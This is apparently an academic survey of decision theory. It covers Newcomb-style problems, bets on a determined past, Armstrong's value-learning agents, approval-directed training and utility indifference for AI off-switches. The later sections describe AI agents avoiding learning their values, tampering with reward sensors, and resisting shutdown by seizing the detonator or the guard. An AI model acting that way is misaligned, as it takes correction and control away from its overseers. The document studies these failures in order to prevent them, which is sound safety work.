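Gallow keeps the same account of causation but changes what a hypothesis holds fixed. Suppose a bet gains $100 if a fair coin lands heads and loses $50 if it lands tails. Someone will toss the coin whether or not the agent bets, and an oracle announces that it will land tails. If the hypothesis specifies only the chances, betting is worth 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (−50) = 25, and the agent should take a bet that it knows it will lose. Some philosophers respond that the oracle's knowledge makes the chance of tails greater than 50%. Gallow thinks the chance is still 50%. But because the result of the toss does not depend on the bet, he thinks the agent should hold both the result and its chance fixed when it supposes that it bets. The hypotheses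 are then "heads whatever the agent does" and "tails whatever the agent does". The agent is certain of the second, so betting has a utility of −50.

Centring, which Rabinowicz wanted Lewis to accept, is not enough to achieve this. If the images are centred and nothing else changes, betting is worth −50 in the worlds where the agent bets and the coin lands tails, but 25 in the worlds where it does not bet. If the agent's credence that it will bet is b, the utility of betting is 25 − 75b, so the rule would still recommend the losing bet when b is less than one-third.

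Gallow's constraint also considerably weakens the argument from Price's game. If the result of the toss stays fixed across the options, the choice depends on the agent's unconditional credence in heads, which is 0.01b + 0.5(1 − b). Tails is the better bet when this is below 1/3, which requires b to be greater than about 0.34. An agent that starts with b = 0.1 values heads at $45.10 and tails at $27.45. But it can't lose anything by betting, so on reflection it should expect to bet, which raises b and switches its preference to tails. It therefore makes the same choice in both versions of the game, but only if it updates on its own inclination, as Joyce recommends.

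The constraint has less intuitive results too. A child knows that either her Christmas present or her sister's contains a toy and the other contains coal. An oracle tells her that she will put a decorative sticker on the present with the toy. Christopher Hitchcock has proposed a rule on which the agent first supposes an act and then updates on the oracle's news. If getting the toy is worth 1, this rule assigns a utility of 1 to putting the sticker on her own present and 0 to putting it on her sister's. Gallow holds that the two acts are equally good, since a sticker cannot move a toy from one present to the other. Anyone who could see into the presents would think it a waste for her to pay for the right to place the sticker. Evidential theorists will side with Hitchcock, for the same reasons that they take one box.

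Foreknowledge is harder to handle when the outcome does depend on the act. In another of Gallow's cases, a pauper is going into battle. He has a 90% chance of surviving if he spends his savings on armour and a 10% chance if he does not. His life is worth 10 to him and his savings 1. An oracle tells him that he will survive. He may conclude that he doesn't need armour, but he has learned only that he will survive, and not that he would survive whatever he did. If b is his credence that he will buy the armour, then with centred images:

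U(buy) = 10b + 9(1 − b) = 9 + b

U(not buy) = 2b + 11(1 − b) = 11 − 9b

Buying is better if b is greater than 0.2, and otherwise not buying is better. So under the theory, either act is the better one if he is confident enough that he will do it. Gallow regards this as the old problem of forecasts, with an oracle in place of a predictor.

An agent should sometimes doubt an oracle's prediction. Suppose smoking is the only likely cause of blackened lungs, blackened lungs cause cancer, and an oracle tells the agent that its lungs will blacken. Reuben Stern's theory recommends smoking, on the grounds that the lungs will blacken either way. Gallow replies that if the agent finds itself not smoking, it has good evidence that the oracle was wrong or that it misremembers what she said, so the agent should not take the prediction for granted while deliberating.

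Overall, Gallow claims that foreknowledge creates no new problem for causal decision theory. This is plausible for a theory that satisfies the constraint about independent facts. Lewis's own version, in which hypotheses about chancy outcomes mention only chances, violates the constraint and has no good answer to the foreknown loss.

### Bets on a determined past

Determinism is the thesis that the state of the world at any time, together with the laws of nature, settles everything that happens. Arif Ahmed devised cases in which an agent that believes this thesis seems to get terrible advice from causal decision theory. In the case that *Causal Decision Theory is false* presents, Billy offers Suzie two bets on a proposition P:

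| | P | not-P |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | +10 | −1 |
| Bet 2 | +1 | −10 |

P is the proposition that the state of the world on Christmas Day, 10 million BC, together with the actual laws, guarantees that Suzie will now lower her hand, which is the signal for Bet 2. Suzie is certain of determinism. She also considers herself free, at least in the sense that decision theory should be able to advise her.

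P is about the distant past, which she can't influence. If c is her credence in P, then:

U(Bet 1) = 10c − (1 − c) = 11c − 1

U(Bet 2) = c − 10(1 − c) = 11c − 10

Bet 1 is better by 9 whatever Suzie's credence in P. But if she takes Bet 1, the past did not cause her to take Bet 2, so P is false and she loses 1. If she takes Bet 2, P is true and she wins 1. She can work this out in advance. V-maximising values Bet 1 at −1 and Bet 2 at +1, so it recommends Bet 2, which is certain to win.

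Lewis's theory excludes Suzie for the same reason it excludes an agent who believes the predictor is infallible, since she has zero credence that she takes Bet 1 while P is true. But the case doesn't need certainty. If she has credence 0.01 that P would turn out true after Bet 1, and the same credence that it would turn out false after Bet 2, then Bet 1 has a value of −0.89 and Bet 2 has a value of 0.89. U is still 9 higher for Bet 1.

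*Causal Decision Theory is false* also describes Bet 1 as a bet against the laws of nature. Suppose Suzie takes Bet 2, and a causal theorist asks what would have happened if she had taken Bet 1. On Lewis's account of counterfactuals, the past stays as it was until shortly before the choice, and then a small miracle, a local breach of the actual laws, leads her to choose differently. Bet 1 therefore pays 10 only in worlds where the laws break, and loses 1 where they hold. By taking it, Suzie would be betting at ten to one that the laws will have failed within five minutes, though she is certain that they will not.

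This case has the same structure as Newcomb's problem with an infallible predictor, but people's intuitions about the two differ. Many thoughtful people would take both boxes even if the predictor were infallible, whereas *Causal Decision Theory is false* reports that everyone who heard about Suzie's bets, in seminars and in pubs, preferred Bet 2. The causal theorists among them insisted that their theory must somehow support that choice. This evidence is informal, but the case also has the advantage that plenty of sensible people believe both in determinism and in their own freedom, while very few expect to meet an infallible predictor.

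Another objection is that the table includes outcomes that cannot occur, namely +10 and −10. If Suzie crosses them out, Bet 2 is the better choice. But Lewis's rule doesn't allow this, because it weights winning 10 by her credence in P, which is above zero as long as she is undecided.

An agency theory of causation, of the kind Price developed with Peter Menzies, could also rescue U-maximising. On this theory, one thing causes another if the correlation between them persists when a free agent manipulates the first. By this test Suzie's choice influences the state of the world in 10 million BC, so P depends on what she does and U-maximising recommends Bet 2. But under determinism, the theory also implies that every human act influences all of its own remote causes. *Causal Decision Theory is false* doubts that such a relation deserves to be called causation, but does not rule out accepting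 this conclusion.

Giving up determinism does not remove the problem either. Suppose the laws are chancy, and that Suzie's credence in a proposition Q about the past is 0.2 if she takes the first of two new bets and 0.8 if she takes the second. The first bet pays 3 if Q is true and loses 1 otherwise. The second pays 1 if Q is true and loses 3 otherwise. The first is better by 2 whether or not Q is true, but its expected gain, given that she takes it, is 0.2 × 3 − 0.8 × 1 = −0.2, while the second's, given that she takes that one, is 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2.

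### Elga's dilemma

A committed causal theorist might accept Bet 1 as an unwelcome consequence of taking both boxes. Adam Elga (2022) argued that the consequences are worse than this. Fusco restates his proof, which concerns an agent who is highly confident in a deterministic theory D and faces two problems.

In the first problem, the agent wins a prize if it raises its hand and D is true, or if it does not raise its hand and D is false. Since it is confident in D, it should surely raise its hand. The second is a Newcomb problem. H is the proposition that the world was long ago in a state that, according to D, leads to the agent raising its hand. The agent receives a large sum m if H is true, whatever it does, and a small extra sum t if it does not raise its hand. A causal theorist does not raise its hand, and so takes the extra sum.

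Write C_R for the agent's credences on the supposition that it raises its hand, and C_N for its credences on the supposition that it does not. To favour raising in the first problem, it needs:

C_R(D) > C_N(not-D)

To favour not raising in the second, however small t may be, it needs:

C_R(H) ≤ C_N(H)

But D cannot be true in a world where the agent raises its hand unless H is true as well, so C_R(D) ≤ C_R(H). And if the agent does not raise its hand, H can be true only where D is false, so C_N(H) ≤ C_N(not-D). Putting these together:

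C_R(D) ≤ C_R(H) ≤ C_N(H) ≤ C_N(not-D)

This contradicts the first requirement. For example, say the agent has credence 0.9 in D on the supposition that it raises its hand. To take the extra sum in the second problem, it then needs a credence of at least 0.9 that D is false on the supposition that it does not raise its hand.

The proof holds however the agent forms C_R and C_N, provided that combinations D rules out, such as D and H without a raised hand, keep a credence of zero when the agent supposes an act. Under that condition, no version of the rule that uses the same credences in both problems can recommend both betting on the laws in the first and taking the extra sum in the second.

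### What to hold fixed

A natural response to Ahmed's case is to hold the laws fixed instead of the past. Suzie would then suppose that if she took the other bet, the laws would still hold without exception and history would have been slightly different all the way back. The truth of P then depends on her act, so she takes Bet 2. But Kment's *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination* shows that a small change to the bet brings the problem back. The new proposition is that the laws, whatever they are, would combine with the past as it actually was to guarantee that she takes Bet 2. If the laws are held fixed, the truth of this proposition does not depend on her act. Bet 1 is again better by 9, even though it is certain to lose.

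Sandgren and Williamson keep Lewis's counterfactuals but deny that an agent should act on all of them. They accept that if P is true, Suzie would win 10 by taking Bet 1. But she knows that this could happen only if the actual laws failed, so counting it as a reason would be wishful thinking. Their theory, Selective Causal Decision Theory, adds two steps before the usual calculation. For each option, the agent sets aside the hypotheses under which that option would involve a breach of the laws, then rescales its credences in the rest to add up to 1. This leaves only not-P for Bet 1, which gives −1, and only P for Bet 2, which gives +1.

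In ordinary decisions, the agent may believe that some outcomes would break the laws of nature without knowing which ones. The agent then sets nothing aside, and the theory agrees with Lewis's. In the usual Newcomb problem, for example, it recommends taking both boxes. Sandgren and Williamson also ask causal theorists who would take Bet 1 why Suzie, if she is not free to break the laws, should do something that can turn out well only if the laws are broken.

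The correction changes the weights, which now differ between options as they do in V(A). In Elga's second problem, an agent certain of D would therefore set aside raising its hand without H and not raising it with H. That leaves m for raising and t for not raising, so the theory recommends raising, as a one-boxer would. The theory escapes the dilemma by giving up the extra sum when the agent knows that the laws themselves serve as the predictor.

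Fusco accepts Elga's algebra but questions whether the agent brings the same credences to both problems. Learning what is at stake changes what an agent expects to do, which changes its credences about the past. Her example is the predictor in Hoboken and Secaucus. An agent that is 75% confident of staying in Hoboken settles on staying when it faces that problem alone. In a second case, the agent faces a Newcomb problem instead. It has $20 in the bank if a second predictor foresaw that it would stay, and it can collect a further $5 by going to Secaucus. Here it settles on going. The agent starts with the same credences in both cases but ends deliberation with different ones, so no single set has to justify both choices.

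What if it faces both problems at once? The payoffs then add up to a new problem:

| | Both predicted Hoboken | Both predicted Secaucus |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in Hoboken | $30 | $0 |
| Go to Secaucus | $25 | $20 |

Neither option is better in both columns, so this is not a Newcomb problem, and causal theorists are not already committed to either answer. At 75% confidence in staying, going is worth $23.75 and staying is worth $22.50.

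In reply, Fusco shows that Elga's proof refutes causal decision theory only with a further premise about the agent's credences. But changes in credence during deliberation do not solve the problem for a causal theorist who keeps Lewis's small miracles. Kment considers an agent that must either assert or deny a deterministic law L and wants only to speak truly. Suppose that if it asserted L, it would speak truly. Then L and the actual past together guarantee the assertion. If the agent denied L with the same past, L would have to be false, so the denial would also be true. Denying L therefore has at least as high a utility as asserting it, whatever the agent's credences, including those it has at the end of deliberation.

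Kment argues that the theory goes wrong because it lets the wrong facts vary. If an agent is certain of a fact that its decision doesn't affect, it should remain certain of that fact when it supposes any of its options. Suzie is certain that, given the actual laws, taking Bet 1 guarantees not-P and taking Bet 2 guarantees P, and her decision doesn't affect this connection. Yet U-maximising holds the past fixed and drops the connection, so it gives her credence c in winning 10 on the supposition that she takes Bet 1. If she keeps the connection, Bet 1 is worth −1 and Bet 2 is worth +1.

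Kment uses this principle to build a theory that combines evidential and causal decision theory. The agent should rank its options evidentially on the assumption that facts outside its influence determine what it does, and causally on the assumption that they don't. Its final assessment is an average of the two, with weights that depend on how likely it thinks each assumption is. Suzie therefore takes Bet 2, and a Newcomb agent that is certain that nothing outside its influence determines its choice takes both boxes. Kment's theory disagrees with Lewis's in some other Newcomb problems, so Kment has to restrict the dominance principle. An agent that accepts the restriction can't always justify taking both boxes by saying that it will be $1,000 better off whatever the opaque box contains.

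## The choice formula of an agent that learns its values

In all these disputes the agent knows what it values and is unsure only about the world, but the value-selecting agents that Armstrong studies are unsure about both. They have several candidate utility functions and learn which one is correct from their programmers, other people or their surroundings while they are already acting. They can therefore interfere with what they learn by not asking a question, asking it when people are tired, or wording it to get the answer they want. Armstrong calls this motivated value selection.

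### The formula and its two readings

Let Corr(u) be the proposition that u is the correct utility function. Armstrong does not assume that there are moral truths for the agent to discover. A fact bears on which function is correct only because the programmers have made the agent treat it that way. The agent chooses the act a for which this sum is highest:

the sum over all worlds w of P(w|e, a) × [the sum over all u of u(w) × P(Corr(u)|w)]

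The expression in square brackets is the value of a single world. The agent weights each candidate's score for the world, u(w), by the probability that u is correct in that world, and adds up the results. Suppose the agent bakes one cake in w, and that one candidate assigns each cake a value of 1 and the other assigns it 0. The world is worth 1 if the programmers have told the agent in w that cakes are what matters, and 0.5 if they have told it nothing and it considers the two candidates equally likely. These probabilities can lie between 0 and 1 even though w is a complete world, so an agent could have all the morally relevant information and still be unsure of its values.

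The other factor, P(w|e, a), is the weight of the world w, which is the probability that the agent is in w, given that it has seen evidence e and "would" choose a. In a footnote to "would", Armstrong cites Gibbard and Harper as well as Lewis, and says he will not try to define counterfactuals because an intuitive understanding is sufficient. He therefore doesn't commit to a decision theory. The wording and the citations suggest a causal reading, but the notation is that of an ordinary conditional probability.

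Let C be the agent's credences after taking e into account, and let V(w) be the value in square brackets. If P(w|e, a) is the conditional probability C(w|a), the whole sum is V(a) and the agent is a V-maximiser. If P(w|e, a) is the causal probability C_a(w), the whole sum is U(a) and the agent is a U-maximiser. V(w) is the same in both cases because a world includes whatever the agent does in it.

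It makes no difference here which version of causal decision theory the causal reading follows. Barnett, in *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, holds that the prominent versions assign the same probabilities, given a correct description of the causal situation. Rabinowicz and others found exceptions, but these don't affect Armstrong's examples.

### Cake or Death

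Armstrong's main example comes from an Eddie Izzard sketch. An agent has credence 0.5 in each of two candidate utility functions, one that counts cakes and one that counts deaths. It can either bake one cake or kill three people. Before it acts, it may ask its programmers which function is correct, and it will fully accept their answer.

| World | What the agent makes | Value if cake is correct | Value if death is correct |
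|---|---|---|---|
| It asks and hears "cake" | One cake | 1 | 0 |
| It asks and hears "death" | Three deaths | 0 | 3 |
| It does not ask | Three deaths | 0 | 3 |

If the agent doesn't ask, it remains evenly split and causes three deaths, because their expected value is 1.5 and a cake's is 0.5.

Armstrong first shows what happens if a designer replaces P(Corr(u)|w) with P(Corr(u)|e, a), a change that he says is common and looks unimportant. The probability that cake is correct is then 0.5 in every world, including the one where the agent has just heard "cake". With the two answers equally likely:

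Ask: 0.5 × (0.5 × 1) + 0.5 × (0.5 × 3) = 1

Do not ask: 0.5 × 3 = 1.5

The agent does not ask, because it knows that after hearing "cake" it would bake one, and its present values rate that cake at only 0.5. Armstrong calls this the naive Cake or Death problem. An agent with this fault will generally resist changes to its values.

The full formula removes the fault. Whichever answer the agent hears, "cake" or "death", is correct with probability 1 in the world where it hears it, so asking is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2. Not asking is still worth 1.5, so the agent asks.

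Asking helps because the agent can learn its values first and then choose whichever product turns out to be better. The expected value of each product stays the same, since the average over the two answers is still 0.5 for a cake and 1.5 for three deaths. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) proves a similar, general result for an agent that refines its values by distinguishing the components of an option it had valued as a bundle. If the agent's current valuation equals the valuation it expects to have afterwards, and it might learn something new, refinement has positive expected value. The agent should therefore keep refining as long as the expected gain exceeds what it gives up to do so.

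In Armstrong's next case, the agent has worked out from earlier observations that the programmers will say "cake". Asking is now worth 1, because it will certainly lead to one correct cake. Not asking is still worth 1.5, because the agent's values stay evenly split if nobody answers. The agent therefore avoids asking. If it could instead make three cakes or one death, asking would be worth 3 and not asking 1.5, so it would give up as much as 1.5 to hear "cake". Armstrong warns that such sacrifices could be very painful for people.

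A causal reading does not help when the agent foresees the answer. The agent is certain of a single dependency hypothesis, on which it would come to value only cake if it asked and its values would stay split if it did not. With only one hypothesis, C_a(w) and C(w|a) are equal, so both readings give 1 and 1.5. Asking does influence the agent's values, and under Lewis's rule an agent takes its influence into account.

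### When asking is only a sign

The two readings also agree in Armstrong's other examples, but they disagree in a variant that is not in his paper. Suppose the programmers already have a settled view, and this view alone determines which values are correct, whether or not the agent asks. Their view also influenced how they wrote the agent's code. Programmers who favour cake tend to write agents that ask, while those who favour death tend to write agents that go ahead without asking.

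The agent has credence 0.5 in each view and thinks it is as likely to ask as not. Its credence that cake is correct is 0.8 on the supposition that it asks, and its credence that death is correct is 0.8 on the supposition that it does not.

| | Programmers favour cake | Programmers favour death |
|---|---|---|
| Ask | 1 | 3 |
| Do not ask | 0 | 3 |

On the conditional reading:

Ask: 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4

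Do not ask: 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 3 = 2.4

On the causal reading:

Ask: 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2

Do not ask: 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 3 = 1.5

The columns are dependency hypotheses, and asking is better in one and no worse in the other. The V-maximiser still refuses a free answer, because asking would be evidence that its programmers want the thing that is harder to make in quantity. Like Lewis's ostrich, it avoids bad news, in this case about its own values. The correlation here is 0.8, but the V-maximiser would refuse to ask at any correlation above 0.6.

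The tickle defence applies if the agent can inspect its own code. Suppose it finds that it is inclined not to ask, and its credence in death rises to 0.8 before it chooses. If its choice then adds no evidence, asking is worth 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 3 = 2.6 and not asking is worth 2.4. The agent therefore asks on either reading. An agent that cannot detect its inclinations so easily needs the causal reading.

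### Conservation of expected ethics

Armstrong's remedy for the foreseen answer adapts a fact about Bayesian updating. An agent that is about to observe either o or not-o cannot expect the observation to move its credence in a hypothesis h in a particular direction, because

C(h) = C(h|o) × C(o) + C(h|not-o) × C(not-o)

By analogy, Armstrong requires that for every candidate u and every act a:

E(P(Corr(u)|a)) = P(Corr(u))

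Here E is the agent's expectation of the probability it will later give to Corr(u). He calls this condition conservation of expected ethics. It still allows the agent to learn. For example, asking can move the probability of cake from 0.5 to 1 or 0 if the two answers are equally likely.

An agent that foresees the answer "cake" violates the condition, since asking would certainly raise the probability of cake from 0.5 to 1. To satisfy the condition, the agent must already be certain that cake is correct. It then bakes one cake whether or not it asks, so both acts are worth 1 and it has no reason to avoid asking. Only the correct formula removes the naive problem, where the probability of cake is 0.5 throughout and the condition has no effect.

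Armstrong found that the condition also does not cover statements that mix values with facts. Suppose the agent can make three of one product but only one of the other, and will learn which is easier to make before it acts. It plans to make three of the easy product, with an expected value of 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. It knows that if it asks, a reliable source will say that the hard product is the correct one to value. It would then make one of the hard product, worth 1, so it avoids asking. Yet cake and death are still equally likely to be correct, and the condition holds.

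He therefore strengthened it to cover every fact h:

E(P(Corr(u)|h, a)) = P(Corr(u)|h)

Let h be the fact that deaths are easy to make. Given h, asking would reduce to 0 the probability that death is correct. The agent must then also assign death probability 0, given h, if it does not ask. It will make the harder product whether or not it asks, so it loses nothing by asking.

The analogy with Bayesian updating is incomplete, though, because the Bayesian equation averages over everything the agent might observe, while Armstrong's condition has to hold for each act separately. Every coherent agent satisfies the Bayesian equation but can still violate Armstrong's condition. In the variant with the programmers' settled view, the agent's credence in cake is 0.8 if it asks and 0.2 if it does not. The average over the two acts is 0.5, as coherence requires, but neither act alone keeps the credence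 at 0.5.

Whether this agent violates the condition depends on how we read the expectation. If the expectation averages P(Corr(u)|w) over worlds with the weights P(w|e, a), it has the same two readings as the choice formula. On the conditional reading, the condition requires that no act be evidence about which values are correct, and the agent violates it. On the causal reading, the condition requires that no act influence which values are correct, and the agent satisfies it because the causal probability of cake is 0.5 for every act.

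A designer could thus prevent the refusal to ask by using causal weights, or by keeping conditional weights and forbidding the correlation. But the correlation may be real, and an agent whose programmers' views have shaped its code would then have to ignore good evidence about those views. The ban also would not settle whether to read the formula conditionally or causally in general. An agent that is certain of its values complies with the ban trivially, but in Newcomb's problem it still takes one box on the conditional reading and both boxes on the causal one.

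Armstrong claimed that an agent with the full formula and the strengthened condition would never avoid learning about its values if it had to give up nothing to do so. It would want to know them only to make better decisions. But he didn't know how to build such an agent. He suggested adjusting its initial probabilities until the equations hold, but doubted that this would work in general. He also thought the condition might be too strong to be useful unless designers limited the facts h that it covers.

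### Later versions of the condition

In *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Everitt and Hutter turned the condition into a restriction on acts. Their agent treats its reward signal as evidence about the true utility function, which gives it an incentive to tamper with its sensor. Suppose rewards are 0 or 1, and the agent has credence 0.5 that a certain state deserves a reward of 1. If it rewires its sensor so that it is sure to receive 1 in that state, it will conclude on receiving the reward that the state deserves 1. To prevent this, the agent may perform only acts after which the probability it assigns to receiving each reward in a state equals its credence that the state deserves that reward. Everitt and Hutter prove that such acts leave the agent's expected credence in every utility function unchanged, and that the agent then has no incentive to tamper.

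They explain the idea with a fridge. Deciding to look inside should not be evidence that there is milk, but seeing milk should. The decision could be evidence, for instance if the person tends to look just after shopping. Their model excludes this by assuming that the true utility function is independent of the state the agent brings about, so it could not represent a case where the agent's choices are evidence of its programmers' views.

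*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes two properties that such a condition might capture. In one example, a child asks a parent which career to take up and follows the answer. Being a banker brings a reward of 10 and being a doctor a reward of 1. If the mother is certain to say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can choose its values by choosing whom to ask, so the learning process is riggable. If each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other, the expected result is the same whichever parent the child asks, so the process is unriggable. This property corresponds to Armstrong's condition without h.

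An unriggable process can still have bad results. For example, an agent is about to play chess, and a coin toss will decide its side, with heads making it White. Normally it gets a reward if its own side wins. Before the toss, it may reverse this, so that it gets the reward if its opponent wins. The probability that it will want White to win is 1/2 either way, but it will choose the reversal, because it is much easier to lose on purpose than to win. The reversal violates Armstrong's strengthened condition, because given that the coin lands heads, it changes the probability that White's victory is the correct goal from 1 to 0.

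Armstrong and colleagues prefer uninfluenceable processes, in which the environment alone determines the correct reward function and the agent only learns what it is. In their framework, an environment gives the probability of each observation after each act, much as a dependency hypothesis does. The agent's prior probabilities for environments do not depend on the policy it is considering, so the framework assumes the causal reading. An agent with this framework would ask in the variant where the programmers' view is already settled.

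### How other formal work fixes the weights

*Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2015) directly addresses how to interpret such probabilities. Leonard Savage's theory uses a probability for each outcome under each act but doesn't specify how to obtain it. This isn't a problem if the agent is separate from its environment, as a chess program is. But if the agent is part of its environment, a hidden state s may affect both its act and the outcome. Evidential theory then weights each hidden state by P(s|a) and causal theory weights it by P(s), just as V and U differ only in the weight on K. Armstrong's P(w|e, a) is unspecified in the same way as Savage's probability, so a designer has to choose one of the two weights.

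The do-operator is not enough to make an agent behave causally. Everitt and colleagues show that a modeller can merge all the hidden states into one and treat the remaining uncertainty as chance in the environment. The agent's predictions about acts and outcomes stay the same, but the causal rule now agrees with the evidential one. For example, the designer of the Cake or Death agent could leave out the programmers' view and record only that asking leads to the answer "cake" 80% of the time, and that death is correct 80% of the time when the agent does not ask. The causal sums would then be 1.4 and 2.4. Everitt and colleagues found no general principle for deciding what belongs in the hidden state.

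Learning values also takes more than one step, since the agent asks first and acts later. Everitt and colleagues found two ways to extend evidential theory to such sequences, because an agent can treat either its next act or its whole plan as evidence. In their example, a parasite makes its hosts fond of cats, and the agent can pay a doctor to find and remove it before a kitten might appear. An agent that treats its whole plan as evidence skips the doctor, because it would not pet the kitten and concludes from this that it is probably healthy. An agent that treats only its next act as evidence sees the doctor. Causal theory has only one extension, because an agent that treats its future acts as interventions learns nothing from them.

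In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) found both theories unsatisfactory. They argue that a utility function determines the best act only when combined with a method for evaluating what would happen under each act. An agent might therefore learn the right values and still choose badly.

Their argument against the evidential method uses an example of blackmail. An agent has credence 0.004 in a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher, who can predict the agent perfectly, finds out whether there is a scandal. He sends a letter demanding $100 million only if there is no scandal and the agent will pay, or there is a scandal and the agent will refuse. An evidential agent that receives the letter pays, because refusing would mean that there is a scandal. Agents that pay lose $100.2 million on average, while agents that refuse lose $0.6 million.

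A causal agent refuses to pay in this case but pays in another, where the researcher has released a virus that will cost the agent at least $150 million unless it pays $100 million. He would have released the virus only if he was confident that the agent would pay. A causal theorist could reply, as Lewis did about Newcomb's boxes, that paying is rational once the virus is out and that the agent loses money because it is predictable. Soares and Fallenstein prefer an agent that chooses a policy before taking its observations into account, and that reasons about copies of itself much as an agent following functional decision theory would. They concede that no satisfactory formal account of this reasoning exists.

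How to interpret "would" is still an open problem. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) describes counterfactuals as notoriously hard to interpret and proposes structural equation models, which statisticians already use for causal inference, as a common foundation for the rival decision theories.

### Agents that maximise an overseer's score

So far the designer has written the choice formula. In reinforcement learning, the agent instead maximises a reward that someone else computes. In *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems*, Oesterheld (2019) asks which decision theory such an agent follows in effect. In his model, an overseer rewards each act a with an estimate of the utility it achieves. This estimate can be a conditional expectation, given a, or a causal one, given do(a). The agent can also maximise either the conditional or the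 causal expectation of its reward.

Whether the agent's own decision theory determines its choice depends on what the overseer observes. Take Newcomb's problem with a predictor that is right 90% of the time. If the overseer sees how much money the agent received, that amount fixes the reward, and the agent chooses according to its own theory. If the overseer sees only which boxes the agent took and calculates the reward as a conditional expectation, the reward is 900,000 for one box and 101,000 for both. The agent's act causes this reward, so even a causal agent takes one box. If the overseer uses a causal expectation instead, taking both boxes earns 1,000 more, so even an evidential agent takes both.

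| | Overseer sees the money | Overseer sees only the act |
|---|---|---|
| Causal agent, causal overseer | Both boxes | Both boxes |
| Causal agent, evidential overseer | Both boxes | One box |
| Evidential agent, causal overseer | One box | Both boxes |
| Evidential agent, evidential overseer | One box | One box |

Once the agent has acted, a causal overseer agrees that the conditional expectation is the more accurate estimate of what the act achieved, but rewarding the agent based on that estimate would teach it to follow evidential decision theory.

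Oesterheld's proof covers single decisions by an agent that already has a model of the world and is known to follow one of the two theories. He left open which theory real learning algorithms follow. In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021) partly answer this for agents that learn from experience how much reward each act brings. In their version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor responds to the agent's probability p of taking one box. Taking one box yields 10p on average, and taking both yields 5 + 10p. The best policy is always to take one box, which yields 10. But taking both yields 5 more at every p, and Bell and colleagues prove that an agent that keeps trying both acts can settle only on always taking both, which yields 5. An agent that stops exploring could still settle on one box, because it might never find out that taking both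 yields more.

Language models are harder to classify. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) uses multiple-choice questions about Newcomb-like problems to measure how similar two models' answers are. Some questions test reasoning ability, and others test attitudes, such as whether to cooperate with an exact copy of oneself. A model's answers need not match the choices it would make when maximising a reward.

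Oesterheld concludes that designers who want the overseer's judgement to be decisive must have the overseer assign rewards before observing the results, although less accurate rewards may slow learning. The training method in *MONA* (2025) comes close to this, because the agent does not optimise for the later consequences of its acts and all foresight comes from the overseer's approval. However, the approval can take several forms. At one extreme, the overseer plays out the rest of the task in the real environment and bases its approval on the final reward, which recreates ordinary reinforcement learning.

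The same choice arises when an overseer scores an agent's decision to ask about its values. Suppose the overseer has the same credences as the agent in the variant of Cake or Death, and sees only whether the agent asks. If the overseer scores by conditional expectations, it gives asking 1.4 and not asking 2.4, so even a causal agent does not ask.

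## Making an agent indifferent to a change in its values

Armstrong did not know how to build an agent that satisfied his condition on expected ethics, so he also described a simpler one. This agent has no credences about which utility function is correct. It follows one function at a time and adopts another when its programmers send a signal. The designer must ensure that the agent neither resists the signal nor tries to cause it. Armstrong's method grew out of an earlier proposal about off switches.

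### The off-switch problem

An agent that maximises a utility function u usually has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it can increase u more while it is running. Suppose a factory agent expects a utility of 10 if it runs all day and 2 if people stop it at noon. If it is sure they will stop it, it would give up almost 8 units of utility to disable the switch.

Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, described a guard who sits with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first hint that it is turning against people. A capable AI would first take control of the explosives, the detonator or the guard, which might be only slightly harder for it than turning against people with no guard there.

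One response is to make the agent believe that nobody will ever press the button. Armstrong objected that "nobody will press the button" is hard to define in basic terms, and that giving a false belief to a very capable system could have unpredictable results. In the discussion under *AI indifference through utility manipulation*, an online post about the proposal, a reader suggested giving the explosion a prior probability of zero. Armstrong agreed that this would have the same effect on the AI's behaviour. But the AI might work out that people had tampered with its prior and change it back, since it would still prefer to survive.

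Armstrong therefore left the agent's beliefs alone and changed its values. To make the AI value destruction as much as a successful rebellion, the designers would need to know how much it valued rebellion. If they knew that, they could lower that value directly. He wanted a change they could make without understanding the AI's utility function.

His solution was to make the agent indifferent to a single chance event. The button sends a signal along a wire, and a random device on the wire almost always lets it through. Let X be the event that the device lets the signal through, and not-X the event that the device blocks it. The designers need to define only this event for the agent. They can make the chance of not-X small enough that the button works in practice, but a chance of exactly zero might interfere with the agent's reasoning about what would happen if not-X occurred.

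### Twin worlds

In the simplest construction, a list of underlying physical variables specifies each world, and one of the variables is whether X happened. Every X-world w then has a twin w*, which has the same settings except that X did not happen. The corrected utility function u′ gives each X-world the utility of its twin and leaves the others unchanged:

u′(w) = u(w*) if X happens in w

u′(w) = u(w) if X does not happen in w

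The variables must determine the rest of history. If "the machine stops at noon" were one of them, the twin of a world with a successful shutdown would be one where the device blocks the signal and the machine stops anyway. The twin's utility would be just as low, so the agent would still have a reason to resist.

Suppose people are sure to press the factory agent's button at noon, the signal gets through with probability 0.999, and disabling the button lowers utility by 1. For an agent that maximises u, leaving the button alone is worth 0.999 × 2 + 0.001 × 10 = 2.008 and disabling it is worth 10 − 1 = 9, so the agent disables it. Under u′, a world where the signal gets through is worth as much as its twin, in which the machine runs all day. Leaving the button alone is now worth 10 and disabling it is still worth 9, so the agent leaves it alone.

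The corrected agent acts as if X were impossible. To see why, let p be the probability of X, and suppose that p is the same whatever the other variables are. A pair of twins then contributes

p × u(w*) + (1 − p) × u(w*) = u(w*)

The probability p drops out, so the ranking of acts depends only on the world where the device blocks the signal. Ranking acts by expected u′ is therefore the same as ranking them by E(u|a, not-X), the agent's expectation of u given the act a and a blocked signal. The agent's beliefs remain accurate, and it still predicts that it will stop at noon.

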